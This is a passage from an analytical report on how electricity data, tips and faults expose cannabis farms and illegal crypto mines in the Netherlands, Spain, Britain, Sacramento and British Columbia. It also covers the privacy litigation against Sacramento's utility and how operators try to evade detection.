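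In two other recent cases, stolen electricity became part of the evidence but wasn't the reported reason for the visit. During a joint inspection of business premises in Zoeterwoude-Rijndijk in September 2026, officials found a farm where the growers were stealing electricity and water, according to Sleutelstad's *Hennepkwekerij ontdekt bij controle bedrijventerrein Grote Polder* (2026). Omroep Flevoland's *Bijna tweehonderd hennepplanten groeiden in kwekerij Almere Haven, stroom illegaal afgetapt* reports that police found 187 young plants in a house in Almere after receiving information that something was wrong there.

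### Spain's large inspection programmes

The numbers are much larger in Spain, where Endesa's distribution company, e-distribución, detected about 72,700 cases of electricity fraud in 2025 and cut off power to around 1,850 indoor cannabis plantations, according to Endesa (2026). It attributed 182.7 million kWh to the plantations.

From 2021 to 2025, cannabis plantations made up about 3% of Endesa's fraud cases but 26% of the energy it recovered. Their share of recovered energy was higher in 2023, at 37% (Endesa, *Electricity fraud has grown by 35% in five years*, 2024), and in 2024, at nearly 30% (Endesa, 2025).

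These shares don't apply to the whole country. Naturgy's distribution company, UFD, opened about 13,300 fraud cases in 2025 and recovered 149 million kWh. The cases included 144 indoor sites, most of them cannabis plantations, which used 4.4 million kWh a year, according to El Español's *Naturgy realizó 46.800 actuaciones contra el fraude eléctrico en 2025* (2026). That is about 3% of the energy UFD recovered. UFD's cases were concentrated in Madrid, Castilla-La Mancha and Galicia. Endesa's network includes areas of Catalonia and Andalusia where the interior ministry says indoor growing is particularly serious.

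The energy figures are partly estimates. Xataka's *13 enganches ilegales cada día* explains that when a distributor has no objective way to work out how much electricity someone stole, Spanish rules let it bill for six hours of use a day for a year. Endesa says an average plantation uses as much electricity as 80 homes. At the household consumption implied by its comparisons, that is about 277,000 kWh a year, but the company recovered an average of 99,000 kWh per plantation in 2025. Either it caught the average plantation after about four months, or its estimates of what plantations use and what they stole don't match.

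e-distribución chooses where to inspect by applying machine learning to data from smart meters and network sensors. Xataka reports that inspections chosen this way find theft about half the time, twice the rate in 2017. That would be better than the 36% Naturgy achieved in its best campaign among customers with a contract. The rate across all of e-distribución's inspections is much lower. In 2024 the company carried out about 428,000 inspections and detected 71,000 frauds, or about one for every six inspections.

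Tips do slightly better than that average. In 2024, public reports led to more than 17,500 inspections and over 3,500 cases, a hit rate of about 20%. In 2025, they led to 22,000 inspections, and the company took action at nearly 6,000 supply points, or about 27%. But these reports accounted for only about 5% of all fraud cases in 2024 and roughly 8% in 2025, so they seem to matter much less to e-distribución than to the Dutch grid operators.

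None of these hit rates is specific to cannabis. Most electricity theft has nothing to do with growing, and e-distribución doesn't say how many plantations its software found. Endesa (2025) said in June that police helped it detect the Andalusian plantations by identifying growing operations inside homes. The company opened 457 cases there in the first four months of the year. Police therefore give the utility at least some of its information, so meter data analysis shouldn't be credited with finding all 1,850 plantations.

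Spain also treats the utility's role differently than Maine does. After inspecting another distributor, the Spanish regulator, CNMC, concluded that distributors must detect and report fraud. The difference makes sense because a distributor that reports a bypassed meter is reporting theft from its own network, while Versant wanted to report customers for high metered use.

In the worst-affected neighbourhoods, a utility can tell from overloads and outages that plantations are present, with little need for software. Endesa says the available power in some areas is up to five times what customers have contracted for, and illegal use still overloads the network. In parts of Málaga, up to 15 fuses blow in a day. After police raids on plantations, supply interruptions have fallen by as much as 90%.

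Stopping the theft is harder than detecting it. Illegal connections often reappear within hours or days, which limits the value of better detection. Workers cover their faces and go in with a police escort, and the company counted 58 assaults on them in 2025.

Large operations also affect people who aren't stealing. In June and July 2026, Endesa and the police inspected La Palma-Palmilla, a district of Málaga where theft was already common, and found fraud in a high share of their inspections, 78%. Afterwards, people tampered with the network to reconnect, and about ten homes lost power for almost three days. The consumer group FACUA and the political group Con Málaga complained that the operations criminalised an entire neighbourhood. Endesa replied that the risk of fire and electrocution justified them.

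### Blown fuses and residents' reports in Britain

Ofgem, the British energy regulator, once estimated that a third of stolen electricity went to cannabis farms. Electrical Review's *Ahead of the game* reports that Ofgem found recently detected farms used an average of about 12,000 kWh a month, 40 times as much as a typical home. That is equivalent to a continuous load of nearly 17 kW, about a third of the load of the Maine house. The figure came from interviews with energy suppliers and network operators and covers only detected farms, so it is weak evidence about undetected ones.

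Ofgem said growers often did not pay for the electricity, either because they had tampered with the meter or because they ignored the bill. If they only ignored the bill, the meter still recorded all their consumption, so a supplier could find the high usage in its billing data, as in Maine, or notice it while pursuing the debt.

Some gangs have avoided the meter on a much larger scale. In March 2025 a court in Liverpool sentenced eight men to a total of more than 28 years in prison for supplying stolen power to cannabis farms across the country. They had posed as a legitimate company repairing utilities under the road. The CPS, the prosecution service for England and Wales, says the operation came to light when police searched an empty shop in Bangor, North Wales. *Eight sentenced in major cannabis production conspiracy* (2025), by the regional organised crime unit NWROCU, traces the investigation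 back to information from Bangor residents in January 2023. The published accounts of the first search and the investigation do not credit a network operator with the discovery.

A tip from a member of the public also led police to an earlier cannabis farm in South Gloucestershire, according to Avon and Somerset Police's *Cannabis plants worth more than £1m seized from South Gloucestershire industrial unit* (2019). Officers found more than 1,000 plants and an illegal electricity supply from a nearby substation. The substation's records might have shown the missing energy, but the police did not need them to find the farm.

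Network faults have exposed other farms. M Group (2025), a contractor, reports that a network operator called it urgently to a residential area after repeated fuse failures and a cable fault. Its engineers found an illegal connection to a six-bedroom house, which they suspected was a cannabis factory, and worked with the police while restoring power to the road. As in Sellingen, supply problems were the first sign, and nobody needed to analyse the load profile.

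Cutting the power can warn the growers. In November 2024, police and engineers entered a disused office block in Wigan and found thousands of cannabis plants but no growers. Ambrose (2025), in *Energy theft How illegal bitcoin and cannabis farms scam grid*, reports that the gang is thought to have fled after the network operator disconnected the stolen supply. The operator may have had little choice, since leaving the connection in place would also have been dangerous.

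Kay (2025) reports in *Criminal gangs increasingly tapping into local electric supply to power cannabis factories* that National Grid, which runs the network in South West England, attended 13 incidents involving illegal connections in 2024–25. The company stressed that this was low for a network covering 14,000 square kilometres. The figure is far below the 457 plantation cases in four months in Andalusia, but it counts only incidents that National Grid attended, so it could leave out farms that tampered with a meter, paid their bills or never caused a problem.

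### Bills, cables and people

The four places differ mainly in where electricity use can be detected. The table compares the data utilities hold and how it reaches the police.

| Place | Growers' electricity | Useful data and who holds it | How it reaches police | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | Metered | Bills, held by the utility | Subpoena for a suspected address | 21 operations searched in one county |
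| Netherlands | Often stolen | Cable load and supply faults, held by the grid operator | Operator reports a suspicion, or a measurement follows a tip | 1,060 farms in 2022 |
| Spain | Often stolen | Smart-meter data, sensors and faults, held by the distributor | Reports and joint operations | About 1,850 plantations in 2025 on Endesa's network |
| Britain | Often stolen or unpaid for | Bills held by suppliers, faults known to network operators | Operators and contractors contact police | 13 illegal connections in the South West in 2024–25 |

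Bills can link power use to a particular customer, but only when the power is paid for. Cable measurements can reveal stolen power, but police need other information to know which building to enter. In the Dutch court case, an anonymous caller supplied the addresses, and in Sellingen, police had to check several homes before they reached the shed.

The sources don't allow a reliable estimate of how often smell, fire or an informant came first. Of the eight individual Dutch and British cases above, four began with information from the public, including the anonymous report that mentioned a smell. Two began with electrical faults and one with an inspection of business premises. The first clue in the eighth case, in Wigan, is unclear. None is reported to have begun with a fire or routine analysis of meter data.

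These cases are a small and uneven sample. Police have a reason to publicise farms found through tips, because they want more people to call. But selective publicity is less likely to explain the fall in Dutch detections, which the grid operators attributed to a lack of reports.

Fires are common enough that they could plausibly lead to the discovery of plantations. Endesa recorded 24 fires in its transformer stations in 2024 from overloads caused by fraud. That figure measures damage to the grid and doesn't show how many plantations firefighters or engineers found as a result.

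The available clues also depend on where the farm is. Stay Energy Safe, a British service for reporting energy theft, cites a figure of 94% for the share of cannabis farms in residential properties. Neighbours on a terraced street may smell the plants or lose their own power. An isolated house in Maine has few neighbours to notice anything, so its electricity bill is a much more important clue.

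## Screening whole populations by consumption in Sacramento and British Columbia

In Maine, police had to suspect an address before they could ask for its electricity records. For about ten years, police in Sacramento, California, instead asked the local utility for a list of every home in a zip code that used more than a certain amount of electricity, then looked for cannabis growers on the list. Municipalities in British Columbia used similar lists to choose homes for safety inspections. These screens also flagged innocent households. Some of those households complained or went to court, so both programmes left a record of false alarms, which enforcement reports rarely include.

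The Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD) is a publicly owned utility with about 650,000 customers. Much of the public evidence about its work with police comes from a lawsuit filed in September 2022. The plaintiffs were the Asian American Liberation Network, a community group, and two local residents who joined later, Khurshid Khoja and Alfonso Nguyen. Their lawyers include the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. Each side chose its evidence to win the case, so the source of each figure matters.

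### A falling threshold

The programme began in about 2014, according to the City of Sacramento's *Opposition to Petition for Writ of Mandate* (2025), the city's main reply to the lawsuit. A police captain concerned about violent crime and dangerous wiring in grow houses arranged for SMUD to supply lists of heavy electricity users.

EFF's *Stipulation Regarding Voluminous Evidence* (2025) includes a table of these requests, and the city also accepted the table. The early requests were quite carelessly worded. On a November 2014 form, police asked for homes in two zip codes using "7 Kwh or more", which presumably meant 7,000 kWh a month. In October 2015 the county sheriff's office asked about homes using over 5,000 watts, although the threshold in other requests that year was 5,000 kWh. An ordinary house can briefly draw 5,000 watts with the oven and clothes dryer on, while 5,000 kWh a month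 is an average load of nearly 7,000 watts.

Police lowered the threshold several times. Most requests in 2015 and 2016 that gave a figure used 5,000 kWh, and some in 2017 used 4,000. By 2023 the threshold was 2,800 kWh. The city says growers had adopted more efficient equipment, so the old threshold missed them. That is plausible, but the lower threshold also covered many more ordinary homes. According to EFF, one SMUD analyst admitted using 3,500 kWh at home in the previous month.

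SMUD's staff sometimes did more than apply the threshold. On several lists from 2016, they crossed out many addresses and labelled the rest "grows" or "growing". One officer told SMUD he would accept a threshold below 5,000 kWh if it could "still almost guarantee a grow". He evidently expected the utility to judge which customers were growers as well as report their electricity use.

The table gives the number of addresses on three lists that SMUD supplied after police asked for homes above 5,000 kWh a month.

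| Zip code | June 2016 | September 2017 | February 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95820 | 55 | 67 | 22 |
| 95824 | 155 | 212 | 72 |
| 95826 | 9 | 10 | 5 |

The 2016 figures leave out the addresses that SMUD crossed out, so they may not be comparable with the later ones. Between September and February, the total for the three zip codes fell by about two-thirds. Sacramento had just introduced penalties of $500 for each cannabis plant above the legal limit of six, which could have driven growers away. But the September list would also have included homes that used a lot of air conditioning in August, and these would have dropped off by February. The lists don't show which explanation is correct. By late April, SMUD had 148 addresses for 95824, though the table doesn't show which threshold SMUD used.

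### From 4,800 homes to four

The procedure became more systematic in July 2023. Roughly every three months, a civilian employee of the police department asked SMUD for the names and addresses of customers in a series of zip codes who had used at least 2,800 kWh in the previous month. The employee removed addresses outside the city and returned the list to SMUD, which checked the remaining customers' load profiles and kept only those with a 12-hour or 18-hour pattern, matching the usual lighting schedules for cannabis. According to the city, police officers received only this final list, without the names.

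SMUD looked for these patterns in hourly readings. SMUD's *Opposition to Petitioners' Verified Writ of Mandate* (2025) explains that its smart meters send these readings every four hours and that about 30 days of data are available for each customer. The meters can't identify individual devices. Unless somebody sees the equipment, SMUD's lawyers said, attempts to explain a usage pattern are "deductive guesses".

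The pattern filter removed nearly every home. In October 2023, the list had 4,800 homes after the city removed addresses outside its limits, and only four of them, or one in 1,200, matched the pattern. The next three rounds, in March, August and December 2024, left nine, six and nine homes.

The threshold of 2,800 kWh was therefore a very weak test on its own. EFF's *First Amended Verified Petition for Writ of Mandate and Complaint* mentions an estimate by the city's cannabis enforcement chief, based on SMUD's data, that about 1,000 homes had illegal grows in 2017. Even if all 1,000 had still been operating in 2023 and had been on the list, nearly four in five of the homes above the threshold would have had no illegal grow.

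It is harder to tell whether the filter worked well. If 100 of those 1,000 grow houses were still operating in October 2023 and all 100 were on the list of 4,800, a filter that caught half of them would have flagged about 50 homes. It flagged four, so either almost all the growers had stopped or the filter missed most of them. Some might also have used less than 2,800 kWh or stolen power that their meters didn't record. The estimate of 1,000 could also have been much too high, because it came from the kind of list whose accuracy is in doubt.

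The filter can also flag people who are doing nothing illegal. California voters decided in 2016 to let adults grow up to six cannabis plants at home. Two 1,000-watt lamps on a 12-hour schedule use 720 kWh a month. In a house that already uses 2,100 kWh, they would bring the total above the threshold and could create a visible 12-hour pattern. SMUD's data can't show how many plants are under the lamps, or whether they are cannabis or vegetables. In its brief, the city acknowledges the plaintiffs' point that the filtered lists sometimes include people who aren't growing cannabis, and argues that this is why police investigate further.

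The city's next step depended mainly on how much electricity the customer had used. Homes that used between 2,800 and 8,000 kWh usually got a warning letter giving the recipient 30 days to correct any violation. If nobody replied, the city typically asked SMUD for newer data and investigated if the pattern continued. The city generally skipped the letter if a home used more than 8,000 kWh or if police had dealt with the occupants or owner before. Officers looked at the house from outside, used public tools such as Google Maps, and applied for a search warrant if they found enough evidence.

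The letters made false alarms less harmful, since an unexpected letter is much easier to deal with than a police visit. But they made the results harder to interpret. When a household's electricity use falls after a letter, the occupants might have shut down a grow room, turned off the air conditioning at the end of summer, or become nervous about their bill. The city won't know whether its suspicion was correct unless somebody inspects the house.

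### The missing hit rate

According to the city's brief, police obtained 575 search warrants from SMUD requests between 2018 and 2023, and 97% of them, or about 558, led to the seizure of an illegal grow.

The 97% is a success rate for warrants. It leaves out homes that police visited or wrote to and then dropped, so it can't show how many of SMUD's alarms were false. It also mostly covers the period before July 2023, when the city says its current procedure began. The 575 warrants average 96 a year, while the four later rounds produced only 28 list entries in just over a year.

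Elsewhere in the brief, the city cites the same page of the same expert report for a different claim, that nearly 97% of its investigations into illegal grows began with SMUD data. Both claims could be true, but the city might have used one number for two different things. If 97% is the share of investigations that began with SMUD data, it doesn't show how many searches succeeded.

EFF says that SMUD passed more than 33,000 tips to police over about a decade. The 558 successful searches equal 1.7% of that total, but this isn't the hit rate either. The tips went to several agencies, including the county sheriff and the Elk Grove police, while the warrants were only those of the Sacramento police. Many homes were also probably listed more than once. In zip code 95828, SMUD listed 403 addresses in late April 2018 and 369 about a month later, probably with most of them repeated. Police may never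 have looked into many of the other tips.

The figures range from 1.7% to 97% almost entirely because of differences in what was counted. To calculate a proper hit rate, the city would need the number of different homes that SMUD flagged and the result of every follow-up, including those that ended with a letter or a conversation at the door. Without these data, nobody can say how many innocent households police investigated for each grow they found, or whether lowering the threshold to 2,800 kWh did more good than harm. Given the base-rate calculation, it would be unwise to assume that the hit rate was high.

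One exchange in the petition suggests that the leads weren't always good. An officer texted a SMUD analyst that a colleague was trying to get his first cannabis warrant that week, but "everything we send out is garbage". He asked whether the analyst could recommend a target. The analyst answered that there was "nothing big" but sent three addresses anyway. This is a single conversation selected by the plaintiffs, so it is weak evidence about the whole programme.

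### Would police have found the grow houses anyway?

The city defends the programme by arguing that police would otherwise have found most grow houses too late, because a robbery, fire or chemical leak may already have happened by the time an ordinary complaint arrives. Its expert cited a 2017 newspaper report of 76 robberies and 11 fires linked to cannabis in the area. The city said it knew of no other effective way to look for illegal grows before something went wrong.

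If nearly 97% of investigations did begin with SMUD's data, the police relied on it heavily, but they might have found some of the grow houses without it. Officers with a regular supply of addresses have less reason to look for other leads, and a neighbour's complaint about a house already on the list may never count as the first clue. Dutch grid operators, by contrast, found far fewer farms after the public stopped reporting them.

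Comparing the illegal grows police found before and after November 2024 would test the city's claim better than the share of investigations that began with SMUD, and it may already be possible. As of August 2025, Sacramento police had not sent SMUD one of these requests since that November. If the city is right, they should have found far fewer illegal grows after the requests stopped, and a larger share of them through fires and robberies. The comparison would still be imperfect, because the number of growers could have changed.

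### Homes flagged by mistake

Nguyen's case is the most detailed account of a false alarm in the Sacramento record. He lives with his elderly mother and uses a wheelchair. According to his account on EFF's website, two sheriff's deputies came to his home without a warrant at about nine one evening. When he refused to let them in, one of them pushed the door open, moved his wheelchair aside and searched the house. According to the petition, the visit took place between 2015 and 2017 and the deputies found nothing.

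Two deputies came again on 29 May 2020. They told Nguyen that SMUD had reported his home for using too much electricity, and accused him of growing cannabis. Nguyen says that when he asked for a warrant, one deputy put a hand over his gun, called him a liar and threatened to arrest him. According to the petition, SMUD denied sharing his data, then admitted it a few days later, but SMUD later argued in its brief that none of the plaintiffs had experienced the data sharing they complained about. The link to SMUD is more certain for the second visit than for the first, because the petition only infers that SMUD's data caused the first.

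The reason for Nguyen's high consumption is less clear. The petition attributed it to an older home, while EFF later attributed it to his spinal injury. Reason magazine mentioned the electric wheelchair he charges at home. The wheelchair alone can't explain much, because a typical wheelchair battery holds only 1 to 2 kWh, so charging it fully every day would add perhaps 30 to 60 kWh a month. A combination of causes is more likely, such as poor insulation and a greater need for heating or cooling.

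Another household on a SMUD list came to the police's attention in the autumn of 2018. The daughter of an elderly woman there told them that her mother wasn't growing cannabis and kept her lights on all the time because she was worried about safety. That can't be the whole explanation either. A 60-watt incandescent bulb left on all month uses about 43 kWh, so it would take more than 90 of them to reach 4,000 kWh. These calculations don't make either household suspicious, because people often don't know why they use so much electricity. An innocent customer may not be able to give police a convincing answer.

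The petition also alleges that SMUD's disclosures led police to customers who were only mining cryptocurrency. This isn't surprising, since a single modern rig can push an average home over 2,800 kWh. But the filter for 12-hour and 18-hour patterns should have excluded a rig that runs nonstop, so SMUD may have flagged these customers before it applied the filter consistently. Because a flat load profile was a reason to remove a customer, hidden mines would be more likely to appear among the discarded names than on Sacramento's final lists.

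Police in England made a similar mistake without screening anyone's bills. In May 2021, West Midlands Police raided an industrial unit in Sandwell, near Birmingham, where they expected to find cannabis. People had been visiting at different times of day, there was a lot of wiring and ventilation ducting, and a police drone had detected considerable heat. Officers found about 100 computers mining bitcoin. The network operator found that the miners were stealing the electricity, so the raid uncovered a crime. But heat from lamps and computers is much the same, and the other clues fitted either kind of site.

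### Claims about Asian residents

According to the petition, Sacramento issued nearly $100 million in penalties for illegal growing in two years, and 86% of the penalties went to property owners with recognisably Asian names. EFF argues that this was deliberate. It alleges that a SMUD analyst left out homes in a mostly white neighbourhood and that a police officer removed the non-Asian names from a list before passing it on. It also quotes messages in which analysts mentioned that suspects were Asian. The city translated its warning letters into Chinese but no other language.

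SMUD denies having targeted anyone. Its lawyers say that one of the email conversations began with a tip that already described the suspects as Asian. They also question whether a text message from an analyst is genuine. They argue that the plaintiffs had "all but abandoned" the discrimination claim by 2025, and that the plaintiffs' own expert accepted that smart-meter data can't reveal a person's race.

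The expert is probably right, but that doesn't settle the question. SMUD's lists included names and addresses with the consumption data, and police chose which zip codes to request. Either could introduce a bias that isn't in the readings. The 86% figure doesn't prove deliberate targeting either, because it covers penalties, not everyone SMUD flagged. A fair test would compare the owners of all the homes above the threshold with the owners police investigated. The court didn't have to make this comparison, because the lawsuit's two claims were about searches and confidentiality.

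### What the court stopped

California law generally bars a publicly owned utility from sharing a customer's consumption data unless another law requires it. The state's public records law does require it when police make a request "relative to an ongoing investigation". The main question was therefore whether a search through whole zip codes counted as an ongoing investigation.

The city argued that this was an ongoing investigation because police had been looking for violations of a particular cannabis law since about 2014, and identifying suspects is a normal part of investigating. The plaintiffs replied that an investigation needs some reason to suspect someone. SMUD's form came preprinted with the words "ongoing investigation", so an officer could make this claim without explaining it. Even so, the paperwork wasn't always in order. In July 2017 a SMUD analyst sent an officer lists for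 the southern part of the city, then asked her to send the form again with wording that would cover all the high users.

In November 2025 Judge Shelleyanne Chang agreed with the plaintiffs. As quoted by EFF, she ruled that regular requests for data on whole zip codes, with no report or evidence of a crime, were "not an ongoing investigation". She also found that SMUD and the police had "developed a relationship beyond that of utility provider and law enforcement".

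The Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026), issued on 8 January, is narrower than EFF's description of the case as the end of a "dragnet" might suggest. The court found that SMUD broke the confidentiality law by answering requests that both used SMUD's own form with the pre-printed claim and covered zip codes on a regular cycle. It ordered SMUD to stop giving police zip-code lists when there is no ongoing investigation. SMUD can still answer a request in a real investigation, such as one into a particular house after a tip.

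The court rejected everything the plaintiffs sought against the city and its police chief. It found that the Asian American Liberation Network had no standing to sue, so only Khoja and Nguyen won. It also rejected the claim that the programme violated the California constitution's ban on unreasonable searches, holding that the constitution doesn't protect a household's monthly electricity total. The programme was therefore illegal only under a state statute, which the legislature could change.

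EFF says public utilities across California should now understand that they can't make such disclosures. The decision gives them reason to be careful, but a superior court's ruling doesn't bind other courts. The state's private utilities were already subject to a stricter rule from their regulator, which requires police to get a warrant or a subpoena approved by a judge.

In February 2026 SMUD (2026) asked the court to remove items from the plaintiffs' bill of costs, and in March EFF (2026) filed a motion for attorney fees; neither filing is an appeal.

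### How much privacy consumption data has

The city based much of its constitutional argument on *People v. Stanley*, a 1999 California appeal. Police who suspected a man of stealing electricity to grow cannabis had asked the utility to install an extra meter on a pole. The meter recorded much more electricity going to the house than the customer was paying for, which amounts to an energy balance for a single home. The court held that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the quantity delivered, because it did not reveal how he used the electricity; a kiln and a room full of orchids could use as much as a cannabis farm.

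Sacramento's programme went further than this in two ways. SMUD searched the records of everyone in a zip code, whereas in *Stanley* police already suspected one house. SMUD also told police whether a customer's load followed a 12-hour or 18-hour pattern, which a monthly total does not show. The city replied that officers never saw the hourly readings. EFF considers this irrelevant, since SMUD searched those readings at the request of the police and gave them the answer. EFF has the better argument here, because police wanted the pattern as evidence of what was happening inside the home.

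A federal appeals court came closer to EFF's view in *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), an Illinois case. It held that a city-owned utility conducted a search by collecting readings every 15 minutes, because the readings can reveal what people do at home. But it found the search reasonable, since the city was running its electricity grid and not looking for criminals. The judges warned that they might decide differently if police had easier access to the data. SMUD argued that its hourly readings are less revealing and that no American court had found that such a programme raises privacy concerns.

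Cases about other kinds of measurement don't resolve the issue. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the US Supreme Court ruled on the agents' use of a thermal camera, though they had also used the suspect's electricity bills. Canada's Supreme Court considered electricity data in *R v. Gomboc* (2010). Calgary police, without a warrant, had asked the power company to record the load at one man's house for about five days, and the recording showed the on-and-off cycle of a grow room. Seven of the nine judges accepted the evidence. Three of those seven relied on a regulation that let the company share customer data with police unless the customer had objected, so the decision is weaker support for warrantless monitoring than a seven-to-two vote would normally provide.

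### Safety inspections in British Columbia

British Columbia amended its Safety Standards Act in 2006 to give municipalities access to consumption data. A municipality could ask the electricity supplier for the addresses of homes with unusually high use. The usual threshold was about 93 kWh a day, or 2,790 kWh over 30 days, almost exactly the figure that Sacramento later adopted.

The official purpose was to prevent fires and electric shocks, so the next step was a safety inspection instead of a criminal investigation. In Surrey, a large city near Vancouver, fire and electrical officials visited the homes with police officers. One couple agreed to an electrical inspection but refused to let the police in, and the city had their power cut off. They challenged this in court, and in *Arkinstall v. Surrey* (2010) the province's Court of Appeal held that letting inspectors enter homes without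 a warrant violated the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. Because the ruling was about entering homes, it restricted how a municipality could use a list more than its ability to obtain one.

In Mission, a smaller community further east, the municipality billed some owners more than C$5,000 after inspections. Several residents said they had never grown cannabis, and one said he had been growing cucumbers in his basement. Residents later brought a class action. The bills gave the municipality a financial interest in concluding that a home had contained a grow room, much as the penalties did in Sacramento.

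Inspections should be better than warrants for measuring a hit rate, because officials also enter homes where they find nothing. But the teams generally gave residents a day or two of notice, so a grower could remove the plants before the inspection. An empty basement with mould and altered wiring might have been a recently cleared grow room, one left by a previous owner, or part of a badly maintained house. Counting only homes with plants would understate the lists' accuracy, while counting every home that the municipality billed would include people like the man with the cucumbers.

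## Theft, dispersal and what went undetected

Sacramento and British Columbia could list only homes whose meters recorded high use. A miner or grower could stay off such a list by stealing electricity or by spreading the operation across so many buildings that none stood out. Operators have tried both, and some have also moved from place to place, disguised heat and noise, or allegedly paid utility staff to help them. The operators who were never detected would reveal the most about the limits of detection, but police have no reports on them.

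### Stealing to keep the bill low

A meter bypass lowers the bill, so it hides a thief well from a utility that only examines bills. But it also creates a gap between the energy supplied and the energy metered, so a utility with a meter on the local transformer may find the thief more easily than a miner who pays for power.

Police say the Ukrainian miner who paid the household rate for almost four years illegally used about 1.15 million kWh between 2021 and 2025. The summary in UNN's report describes all of this as unmetered, but police tie only about a third of it, more than 400,000 kWh, to a specific period of theft, from October 2024 to June 2025. They say he tampered with the meter at industrial premises he rented in 2024 on the edge of the city of Zhytomyr, and did the same at his house in March 2025.

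If the other 750,000 kWh went through the household meter, the house drew an average of about 21 kW over four years, enough for six modern rigs. Its monthly use would have been around 15,600 kWh, more than five times Sacramento's threshold, and the supplier could have noticed this in its billing data at almost any time. On that assumption, the household tariff was misused for about four years, while the alleged tampering lasted about nine months. The figures come from police, and the investigation was still under way when UNN reported them.

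During those nine months, the stolen power averaged about 61 kW. That would be 44% of the power delivered through the transformer in the earlier illustration, but only 1.5% of the power delivered through the feeder. An engineer could easily attribute the smaller share to an error in the expected loss.

Some thefts have lasted longer. Thai investigators believe that the operators of the Samut Sakhon warehouses stole power for more than a year, and those of the Pathum Thani mine for more than two. These figures cover only operators who were caught, so they would omit a miner who stole power for five years undetected and then sold the machines.

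### Splitting up and moving on

Dispersal, or splitting one operation across many small sites, can work even against a utility that knows exactly how much each customer uses. But every extra building needs a lease, an electricity account, an internet connection and somebody to repair the machines. The table shows this trade-off for an imaginary mine with 286 modern rigs, which together draw about 1 MW. It assumes that each building, whatever its size, has a 1% chance per month of being reported by a neighbour or landlord.

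| Buildings | Rigs in each | Load of each | Monthly use of each | Chance of at least one report in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 286 | 1,000 kW | 720,000 kWh | 11% |
| 10 | about 29 | 100 kW | 72,000 kWh | 70% |
| 100 | about 3 | 10 kW | 7,200 kWh | over 99.9% |
| 286 | 1 | 3.5 kW | 2,520 kWh | over 99.9% |

Only the buildings in the last row fall below Sacramento's threshold of 2,800 kWh, and only if they use almost no electricity for anything else. A miner who wanted to pay for all the power and stay below the threshold would need 286 nearly empty houses.

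The last column makes dispersal look worse than it is, because the operator loses only one building per report. If the monthly risk is the same everywhere, the operator loses an average of 11% of the rigs in a year, however many buildings there are. Dispersal mainly reduces the chance of losing everything at once. Small sites may also be safer than the table assumes, since one rig makes less noise than 286.

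Dispersal is much less effective if one discovery leads police to the other sites. In Britain, the search of a single empty shop in Bangor exposed a gang that had supplied stolen power to cannabis farms across the country. Scott (2026), in *Crypto Miners Steal Billions In Power Across Southeast Asia*, reports that police in the Johor case raided the four premises over two days and seized vehicles and routers as well as the machines. Police evidently knew about several of the sites before they finished with the first. Shared technicians, vehicles and bank accounts can connect buildings that look unrelated in the electricity data.

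The known mines were far too large to pass as households. The Johor premises held about 18 machines each, which would draw 62 kW. In North Sumatra, Indonesia, police raided ten sites in December 2023 and seized more than 1,100 machines, or about 110 per site. At 3.5 kW per machine, each site would draw roughly 385 kW. Operators in both places had spread their machines across multiple sites, but the Johor group relied on meter bypasses to keep the consumption off its bills. There may be other miners with only one or two rigs per house, whom a consumption screen would miss.

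Cannabis growers can split an operation across several houses. Two 1,000-watt lamps on a 12-hour schedule would bring an average US home's electricity use to 1,585 kWh a month, well below Sacramento's threshold. But plants need far more attention than computers. A grower with 100 houses would need people to water, trim and harvest in all of them, and neighbours may notice the visits. The anonymous caller in the Dutch court case mentioned frequent short visits as well as the smell.

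Malaysian miners also move between empty shops and deserted houses, according to the Bloomberg report in The Star. The deputy energy minister, Akmal Nasrullah Mohd Nasir, sees this as a sign of organised crime. The Johor machines had been running for only about a month when police arrived. If a utility takes longer than that to notice a gap, identify the building responsible and arrange a raid, the miners will have left before inspectors arrive.

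Relocation also makes the official totals harder to interpret. A single group that moves its machines could account for several of the nearly 14,000 premises that Malaysia's utility has identified, so the number of separate operations could be much lower.

### Disguises, landlords and paid officials

Some Malaysian miners install heat shields to make their machines less visible to thermal cameras, but the heat still has to leave the building or the machines would soon overheat. Eighteen modern rigs give off as much heat as about 40 household fan heaters. Miners have also played nature recordings to cover the noise, but the recordings themselves drew complaints. They protect their entrances with cameras, heavy security and broken glass, which seem out of place at an abandoned shop. News reports cover only the disguises that failed.

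Rented buildings separate the operator from the electricity account. The Malaysian advice to landlords to transfer accounts to their tenants wouldn't help if the tenant had signed the lease on behalf of the real operator. Saaidal Razalli Azzuhri, a telecommunications expert quoted by Scott, wants companies to disclose their real owners and police to trace bank transfers and cryptocurrency wallets. He also recommends monitoring transformers. A transformer meter can help find the building, and financial records can then help find the people behind it.

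Corrupt staff can defeat both. The four current and former utility staff accused of helping the Thai network of 3,642 machines allegedly received roughly 0.4 to 1.6 million baht a month together. At 4 baht per kWh, the machines would have used about 40 million baht of electricity a month. If the accusations are true, the miners paid 1% to 4% of the value of the stolen power for protection.

Collusion also makes it harder to learn from undetected sites, because outsiders cannot tell whether the equipment missed a mine or an employee ignored the reading.

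### Why raids can't give a detection rate

The detection rate is the share of all hidden sites that the authorities find. Raid figures alone can't establish it because they leave out undetected sites. The nearly 14,000 premises found in Malaysia could be 90% of the country's illegal mines or 10% of them.

Case reports also give a skewed picture of hidden sites, because police more easily find those that are noisy, badly wired or unusually large. The mines in news reports may therefore differ a lot from the typical mine. Investigators who look only for sites like those already found will tend to confirm this picture, much as the Spanish and Brazilian utilities kept inspecting the neighbourhoods where they had found theft before.

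Comparing two independent methods of detection can give an estimate of how many sites both missed. Suppose transformer meters reveal 200 mines in a city and neighbours report 100, with 20 mines on both lists. The meters found 20% of the mines that neighbours reported. If they also found 20% of all mines, the city has about 1,000, of which 720 are on neither list. The estimate is too low if the same mines tend to be easy to detect both ways, for example because they are large. To use this method, police would have to keep recording tips about sites they already knew of. The national totals from Malaysia, the Netherlands and Spain don't show how many sites were found independently by two methods.

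Another way, possible for bitcoin, is to start from a total that includes the hidden sites. Miners compete to add blocks of transactions to a shared record, and the network adjusts the difficulty of the calculations so that a new block appears about every ten minutes. Anyone can use the difficulty and the pace of new blocks to estimate how many calculations all miners, including hidden ones, make per second. This number is the hashrate, measured in exahashes per second (EH/s), or quintillions of calculations per second.

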